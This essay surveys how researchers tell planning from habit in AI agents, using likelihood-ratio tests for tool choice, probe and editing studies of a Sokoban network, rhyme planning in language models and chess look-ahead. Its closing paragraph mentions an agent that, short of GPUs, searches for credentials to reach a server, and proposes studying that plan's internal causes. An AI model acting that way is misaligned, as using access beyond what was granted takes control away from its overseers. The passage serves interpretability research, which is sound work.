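*Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks*, by Thomas Miconi and others, describes the Obelisk Team's agents, which acted in a simple grid world with zombies, "angels" and blocks. Zombies took points from an agent by touching it, angels killed zombies, and the agent could use a block once, either to kill something or to break through a door. Training could include any two of these elements but never all three. The test included all three, so only the three-way combination was new.

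In the test, the agent starts among zombies with a single block nearby. One closed room holds angels and another holds a cow as a distraction. Killing a zombie with the block earns points immediately, and the agent learned to do this in training, so an agent acting from habit would use the block that way. But the other zombies would then keep attacking. The best plan is to break the angels' door and let them kill all four zombies, for a total of 8 points.

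Before each real attempt, the agent ran three simulated ones. It rarely opened the angels' door in the first simulation, but with an accurate simulator it usually did so after all three. Its score was still well below 8. The main weakness was its learned model of the world, which often predicted the next observation badly. With the real simulator in place of that model, the agent opened the right door about 85% of the time.

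They also ran a revaluation test, changing only the points the agent received when an angel killed a zombie in its simulated attempts. With the usual 2 points, the agent later opened the door in 86% of real attempts. This fell to 61% with 0 points and 25% with a penalty of 4 points. The agent's weights were the same throughout, so a fixed habit can't explain the difference.

A planner would still have a reason to free the angels, so the 61% is not a sign of habit. Freeing them earns nothing directly, but they remove zombies that would reduce the agent's score. The 25% is harder to reconcile with planning, since four kills would reduce the score by 16 points. The agent may have had some remaining bias toward the door, or it may not have used its simulated experience well.

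For these reward tests, the researchers used the real simulator instead of the agent's own model to predict consequences, so the agent's three rehearsals were accurate. The experiment is strong evidence that the agent's choice depends on simulated consequences, but weaker evidence about whether the agent can predict them itself. The researchers had also built the rehearsals into the system, so the agent didn't have to discover that thinking ahead was useful.

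### Two equally practiced tools

The two-box experiment can easily be adapted for a language-model agent. Suppose the agent has two tools for packaging files, with made-up names so that it can't guess from its training text what they do. In training, it uses each tool equally often and earns equal rewards. It also sees, without any reward, that people can edit files packaged with one tool but not files packaged with the other. The test task is to send a colleague a draft that they will need to revise. Only the tool that keeps files editable will work, and the agent's past rewards don't favor it.

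If the agent chains rewarded behaviors, it should choose the right tool about 50% of the time. If it plans, the tester might predict 90%, allowing for some mistakes. Suppose it chooses correctly in 17 of 20 independent tests. The likelihood ratio compares how probable each explanation made this result:

$$\frac{0.9^{17} \times 0.1^{3}}{0.5^{20}} \approx 175.$$

So the result is about 175 times as probable if the agent plans as if it chains. (The 3 errors could be arranged among the 20 tests in 1,140 ways, but this number is the same for both explanations and cancels out.) Each correct choice multiplies the ratio by $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$, and each error multiplies it by $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$, so one error cancels almost three correct choices.

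| Correct choices out of 20 | Explanation favored | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Chaining | About 340 to 1 |
| 14 | Chaining | About 4 to 1 |
| 15 | Planning | About 2 to 1 |
| 17 | Planning | About 175 to 1 |
| 20 | Planning | About 127,000 to 1 |

A ratio of 175 to 1 means that the test result should multiply the earlier odds that the agent plans by 175, not that those odds are now 175 to 1. Someone who thought chaining 100 times as likely as planning before the test should now think planning 1.75 times as likely as chaining.

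The same calculation shows that we can learn little from two pigeons. Cook and Fowler's birds touched the flat box first in three of the five tests. If we treat each first touch as a choice and use the same 50% and 90%, this favors chaining by only about 4 to 1. Even that ratio overstates the evidence, because repeated tests of the same bird aren't independent.

The tool test could have the same problem. If the tester runs one task 20 times, a model with an arbitrary bias toward one tool's name will choose that tool nearly every time, and for half of such models it will be the tool that works. The tester should therefore vary the tasks and tools between runs, and alternate which tool has which name and which comes first in the prompt. A model that always chose the same name would then be right about 10 times out of 20.

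A model may also prefer one option over another when both earn equal rewards. Brown and Young trained agents to reach a single colored shape in each environment, then offered them pairs of shapes that they had never had to choose between. To see whether the agents had consistent preferences that training hadn't specified, Brown and Young used some of the agents' choices to give each shape a score, like a chess player's rating, and tested whether the scores predicted their other choices.

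The tool tester can similarly measure the agent's preference on tasks where both tools work, and use the result as the prediction for chaining. This can change the conclusion. If the agent already chose the useful tool 80% of the time on such tasks, 17 correct choices out of 20 would favor chaining by only 1.08 to 1.

### Can a skeptic redescribe a success?

Even after 17 correct choices, a skeptic can argue that the agent was recombining what it had learned, using a richer representation than the tester assumed. Perhaps it had learned to group tools by whether people can edit the results, and had a habit of choosing an "editable" tool whenever a task mentioned revision. This explanation also predicts about 90% correct choices.

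The objection is reasonable, because what looks like planning depends on the representation. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains how a simple learning rule that normally just stores how well things have gone can produce flexible choices if its input already lists the situations likely to come next. An observer who assumed that the input contained only the current situation would wrongly conclude that the learner was planning.

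Fixing the rival explanation's prediction in advance at least prevents the skeptic from changing it to fit the result. The result is 175 times as likely under planning as under recombination with a predicted success rate of 50%. If the skeptic had instead said beforehand that recombination could produce any success rate, all equally likely, each of the 21 possible scores would have a probability of 1/21, and the result would be only about 4 times as likely under planning. This vaguer prediction fits the result better, but it gives no indication of what the agent will do. If the skeptic could wait for the result and then choose a rate of 85%, the result would be about 1.3 times as likely under recombination as under planning. That would not be evidence for recombination, because the skeptic could choose a rate to fit almost any other result just as well.

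The richer explanation could be right even though the skeptic thought of it late, but it is a new hypothesis and needs its own test. For example, the tester could tell the agent that a software update has reversed the effects of the two tools. An agent with a habit of choosing the tool it learned to call "editable" should keep choosing that tool, whereas a planner that understands the message should switch. The skeptic could reply that the agent also has a habit of updating its groups when it reads about changes, and the tester would then need a case where that habit fails.

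The skeptic can't keep doing this indefinitely without changing what the two sides disagree about. They may eventually have to say that the agent represents what each tool would do to the file and how well the result would suit the colleague, and that it habitually picks the option that suits best. An agent that does this is planning, and whether to also call it recombination is only a question of terminology.

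No series of tests can refute recombination in general. A test can only count against the versions someone has specified, and the true explanation may be one nobody has thought of. The tester may also have started with the wrong representation.

Supporters of the planning account can explain away a failed prediction in the same way. If the agent chooses the wrong tool, they can say that it planned correctly but misunderstood the tools, or that it had a different goal. So they also have to state in advance what they think the agent knows and what it is trying to achieve.

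### When a failure reflects missing knowledge

A planner that doesn't know what the two tools do can only guess, so it will also choose correctly about half the time. A score of 10 out of 20 is therefore evidence against planning only if the tester has good evidence that the agent knew which tool would work. The simplest check is to ask copies of the agent, in separate conversations, what a colleague could do with a file from each tool. If the copies don't know, the score reflects the agent's lack of knowledge and isn't evidence about how it chooses.

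How a model is trained can determine whether it has the relevant knowledge at all. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to move around grids. The model trained on random walks developed something like a map. The models trained on efficient routes to a goal did not, and relied on the directions in the path so far. If a familiar route were blocked, a model without a map might fail to find another because it had never learned how the places were connected.

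Sometimes a model has knowledge that it doesn't use. Guo and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the results of actions in a household game, such as whether an object would be clean, from a model's activations before the action happened. The probes were more than 97% accurate, even on cases where the same action had different results and even for a model that had never trained on the game. On a network with random weights, they were only 65–68% accurate. The activations of the model that had learned by imitation contained this information just as clearly, yet that model failed in 40% of unfamiliar games.

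These failures are better evidence against planning than the pigeons' failures, because they probably didn't come from ignorance of what the actions do. But a probe can find information that the model can't use, so the tester should also check that the model can answer questions about the results. If it answers correctly and still chooses the wrong tool half the time, it probably isn't using that knowledge to choose on this kind of task. It may still plan on others, as Gemma-2-2B did on some programming problems.

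## Looking inside the network for a plan

Behavior can't always reveal how a system, or a person, chooses actions. In *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues explain that researchers mostly infer planning by fitting computer models to people's choices, which can make a sophisticated habit look like planning, or planning look like a habit.

Recordings from rats' brains give more direct evidence of planning. Some cells in the hippocampus normally indicate where a rat is. When the rat pauses at a fork in a maze, their activity instead represents places farther along the possible paths, and it closely matches the route the rat then takes. With a neural network, researchers can also edit the activity and see whether the system acts differently.

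### What would count as a plan

Strong internal evidence of planning would show that a network represents an action or outcome before it occurs, and that it also represents alternatives and favors one because of their expected outcomes. It would also show that changing these representations changes what the network does.

A model can represent its future outputs without planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict the model's later outputs from its internal state, but the model isn't working toward any of them. A delivery robot with one stored route per address represents its future turns and acts on them, but it never compares routes.

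Comparison is the hardest requirement to demonstrate. It also matters most here, because a habit can include an expected outcome without any comparison to other outcomes.

### A network that plays Sokoban

The best-understood case is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares.

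The network learned by model-free reinforcement learning, without being given a search procedure. It earned 10 points for solving a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and it lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

Its design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, makes it unusually easy to study. The network carries a memory of 96 channels from one move to the next, with 32 channels in each of three layers. Each channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. Before every move, the network runs its three layers three times. Each layer updates the numbers at every square using those at that square and its neighbors. It does this with small tables of weights called kernels, which are the same everywhere on the board. Detailed information therefore spreads about one square per layer.

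*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Thomas Bush and colleagues, uses linear probes to look for plans in such a network. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. They could also predict that either event would never happen. The probes used only the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square, yet they predicted far more accurately than probes that used the board itself.

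When Bush and colleagues drew these predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets as the network kept computing. In some levels, a short route appeared first, then a longer one replaced it because the short one wasn't possible.

They then built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the activity pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and they added the pattern for taking the long route at its start. The agent then solved the level by the long route in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layer they edited, compared with 28–34% for random patterns of similar size. Edits to a box's route instead of the agent's own worked in 56–81% of cases, compared with 4–32% for random patterns.

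### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explain much of how a network of this design constructs its plans. They could read the plan directly from 59 of the 96 channels, which they call path channels. A "box right" channel, for example, has a high value on each square from which the agent will push a box to the right. If a box has to go down twice and then right twice, two squares are high in a "box down" channel and two in a "box right" channel. Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps and others cover steps 10 to 50, so the network can store two pushes in different directions from the same square, one for now and one for later.

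To test whether the network relies on these stored routes, the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous move, but let the channels recompute their values from the current board. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. The same erasure in the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

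The network extends routes using what the researchers call plan extension kernels. When a square's "box right" value is high, one such kernel raises the same value for the square to its right, because the push would move the box there. Another works backward from the target. Suppose a box stands on square 1 of an empty corridor and its target is square 7, so the agent has to push it right from each of squares 1 to 6. In an idealized version, squares 1 and 6 start with high "box right" values. The first update adds squares 2 and 5, and the second adds 3 and 4, which completes the route in two updates instead of the five it would take to build it from the box alone.

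Other kernels let a route turn by passing activity to the channel for a different direction. They are weaker than the kernels for going straight, so a route usually turns only when it can't continue straight.

Walls put negative values into the path channels. If square 4 of the corridor were a wall, the route from the box would stop there, and the backward kernel would carry the negative value back along the route. The route would fade, and a weaker alternative could then grow. Taufeeque and colleagues observed this in a level where the search back from the target went past the correct turning and hit a dead end. The route faded back to the turning, and the correct route grew from there. When they made the negative values at the wall positive, the network kept the bad route, and its plan went through the wall.

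They tried the same edit at places in 512 levels where part of a route had suddenly faded next to a negative value. The edit kept the route from fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-range channels and 48.9% in the short-range channels, where negative values also have other functions.

The network chooses between routes by competition. On each square, the short-range channels for different directions suppress one another, so a small advantage grows until one direction remains. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, both were active at first, but one soon eliminated the other. After the researchers removed the connections between the "box down" and "box right" channels, both routes stayed active.

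This comparison doesn't exactly match what the training rewarded. Training subtracted 0.1 points for each step, so a route of 7 squares should be better than one of 13. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with both routes almost complete, each missing its last two squares, and it took the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it took the shorter one. The network seems to choose the route that first connects strongly to the target. Shorter routes usually connect first, so this rule rarely makes the network take the longer one.

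Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed the same kinds of channels and kernels. The account still doesn't explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan needlessly.

### More time on the same board

A network that builds its routes gradually should perform better after processing the same board several times, whereas a lookup table would not. Taufeeque and colleagues report that the solve rate of this type of network rises by 4.7% when it receives the first image of a level ten times.

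Bush and colleagues made their agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers. The routes their probes decoded then predicted the agent's later moves more accurately, although nothing on the board had changed. They also examined copies of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training. The copies that gained most from extra time tended to be the ones whose routes the probes could decode best.

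*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it extra time to plan, and that training encourages this behavior.

If a network performs better with extra time, that is evidence against the idea that it only retrieves a stored response. It doesn't prove that the network compares alternatives, because the network could spend the time extending a single route. In this case, the mechanism also predicts the improvement, since a route needs several updates to cross the board.

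### One mechanism, two descriptions

Every part of this planner is local and learned. A kernel relates a square to its neighbors, and every route is an arrangement of pushes in four directions. So the network recombines what it has learned, and it also plans, at least in a simple way. The kernels predict where a push would put a box, the targets supply the goal, and the fading and competition between routes determine what the network does. As Carlsmith says of goal-directed computation in general, the network's planning consists of small steps that aren't themselves goal-directed.

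A network with the same pieces but no comparison would often behave the same way. It could extend routes, but dead ends wouldn't weaken them and directions wouldn't suppress one another.

| Level | Extension only | Extension with fading and competition |
|---|---|---|
| One open route | Finds it | Finds it |
| A dead end just past the right turning | Keeps the route into the wall | Drops it and takes the turning |
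| Two good routes for one box | Keeps both active, with no clear next push | Settles on one |

The experiments that disabled fading and competition support the lower two rows of the table. A tester who used only levels with one open route would not see the difference.

The pieces also don't determine how far the network can plan. On large boards, routes fade before they connect, because training used only small boards. If each extension kept 80% of a route's strength, for example, about 1% would remain after 20 squares. Strengthening the kernels by a fifth would raise the 80% to 96%, leaving about 44% after the same distance. The real network isn't this simple, but when Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the relevant weights by 1.2, without adding any new primitive, it could solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares instead of 15 by 15.

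MacDermott asked whether a collection of habits could behave like a competent planner. In Sokoban, a collection of local rules does, but its plans cover only the boxes and the agent's own steps, so we can't infer from this case whether a system that plans well in one area will plan in others.

### Rhymes that a language model chooses in advance

A language model has no board where researchers can look for a plan. They can instead look for a plan when the model writes a rhyming couplet, because the first line restricts the last word of the second line long before the model writes that word.

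*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to improvise and find a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line.

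To find these features, they trained a more interpretable network to imitate part of the model. They then tested the features by editing the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, quote one such line, "His hunger was a powerful habit". It no longer contained a comparison beginning with "like", a word Lindsey and colleagues had traced partly to the "rabbit" features. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" from another poem, the model was likely to end the line with "green", but only if they made the edit at the line break.

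In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" and "green" in turn, and the model ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a line about boxes of books, for instance, the model wrote "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green".

These edits show that the model represents a future word and uses it to write the words before it. The evidence that it compares alternatives is weaker. Two candidates were active at once, and suppressing one led the model to use the other, much as with the routes in Sokoban. But the experiment doesn't show that the model predicted how each version of the line would turn out. The researchers also found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or their tools may have missed the plan.

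### How general is this in language models?

Maar and colleagues looked for the same behavior in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over lines ending in one sound, subtracted the average for another sound, and added the difference to the model's activations at the end of a new first line. This changed the rhyme in every model. It also changed the words before the rhyme. When they removed the first line and the final word of the couplet and let the model fill in the ending, it chose a word with the intended sound more often than chance. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal, though weaker in small models.

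Hanna and Ameisen used a stricter definition of planning and reached a more cautious conclusion about the Qwen-3 models. Under their definition, the model's representation of a goal must cause it to write both the later word and a context that suits that word. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" must already represent "accountant" to choose "an" as the next word. The model with 14 billion parameters wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them fivefold corrected many errors.

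The same models did little planning in couplets. Near the end of the second line, they retrieved the sound of the first line's ending and only then worked toward a rhyme. Steering the larger models toward a new rhyme succeeded about 40% of the time, but the words they wrote before the rhyme didn't make it easier to reach. Hanna and Ameisen describe the models' planning abilities as piecemeal, because a model may learn to plan for "an" without learning to plan for a rhyme. Maar and colleagues similarly found that rhyming and answering questions relied on different parts of a model.

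The two couplet results are easier to reconcile than they seem. Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in every model by editing the last word of the first line. But that edit would also work on a model that chooses its rhyme only at the end of the second line, because it changes the sound the rhyme has to match. Maar and colleagues' test with the first line removed is better evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, so it could still supply a rhyme whatever the model had written in between.

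The largest of these open models has 32 billion parameters, and both studies found more planning in larger models, so the strongest current models may well plan more.

### Plans that a network doesn't use

A researcher may decode a plan that has no effect on behavior. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found this with couplets. In large models from three families, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. The researchers then replaced those activations with ones from a line with a different ending. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme in up to 63% of samples. The swap had almost no effect in the 13 other models, even a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, because those models took the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line.

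The 63% is rough because it comes from only five pairs of prompts, but the contrast with the other models is large. Maar and colleagues also found that edits at the line break worked well in Gemma-3-27B but in few other models.

As Ma and Rui acknowledge, even a successful replacement shows only that a model responds to a plan someone has inserted. The model might not rely on its own plan in the same way. Deleting the plan during normal operation is a useful second test. The Sokoban network passes this test, because erasing the stored routes greatly reduced its solve rate.

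A system may also make a plan and then act against it, so its behavior alone may not reveal the plan. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked inside Leela Chess Zero, whose policy network picks a move without any search program around it. They chose puzzles with one best line of play that is hard to find without thinking ahead. Altering the network's activations on the squares where later moves of that line would land had an unusually large effect on its choice of the first move. This was strong evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them to choose its next one, but the researchers followed only one line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several.

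Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. He also gives evidence that it considers more than one line. How much it does this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the 2024 tests on puzzles that the network "forgets" and finds that look-ahead works normally on them, but learned preferences then override it. A network can therefore contain a good plan and still play the habitual move, so finding a plan isn't enough to predict an action.

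### Plans that might be habits

The opposite objection is that even if a state looks like a plan and controls behavior, it may be only a learned habit. The delivery robot's stored route would pass most of the tests in this section, because someone could decode it, edit it and watch the robot go somewhere else.

A stored route can't adapt when the reasons for choosing it change. Bush and colleagues show examples where walls appear or disappear in the middle of a level and the Sokoban agent's represented route changes to suit. The agent also forms sensible routes in levels with more boxes than it ever saw in training. Together with the fading at dead ends, this makes it very unlikely that the agent relies on a stock of memorized routes. A skeptic could call this a habit of extending routes plus a habit of dropping blocked ones, but as in the test with two tools, that is a description of a planner.

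The objection has more force against the evidence from language models. A model might write "an" before "accountant" because it learned "an accountant" as a set phrase. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also choose correctly between "is" and "are" before a number they still have to calculate, as in "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1". A set phrase is a much less plausible explanation there. The evidence from rhymes is harder to defend. "Grab it" might activate "rabbit" by association, and a model could have a general tendency to write toward whatever word is active. To rule this out, researchers would have to change how well each candidate word fits the line, for example by making "rabbit" absurd in context, and check whether the model switches to "habit" before it starts writing.

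Researchers could look for similar evidence in the agent that runs short of GPUs. They would need to find an internal state that represents access to the server and appears before the agent starts looking for credentials, then check that removing that state stops the search. They would also change the agent's estimates about the alternatives, such as how quickly a request for more computing power would succeed, and see whether the internal state and the action change too. This would be much harder than the Sokoban experiment, where each part of the plan corresponds to its own square of the board. Hanna and Ameisen think researchers could trace a high-level action, such as a refusal or a suggestion, back to its internal causes, but they note that few have tried.
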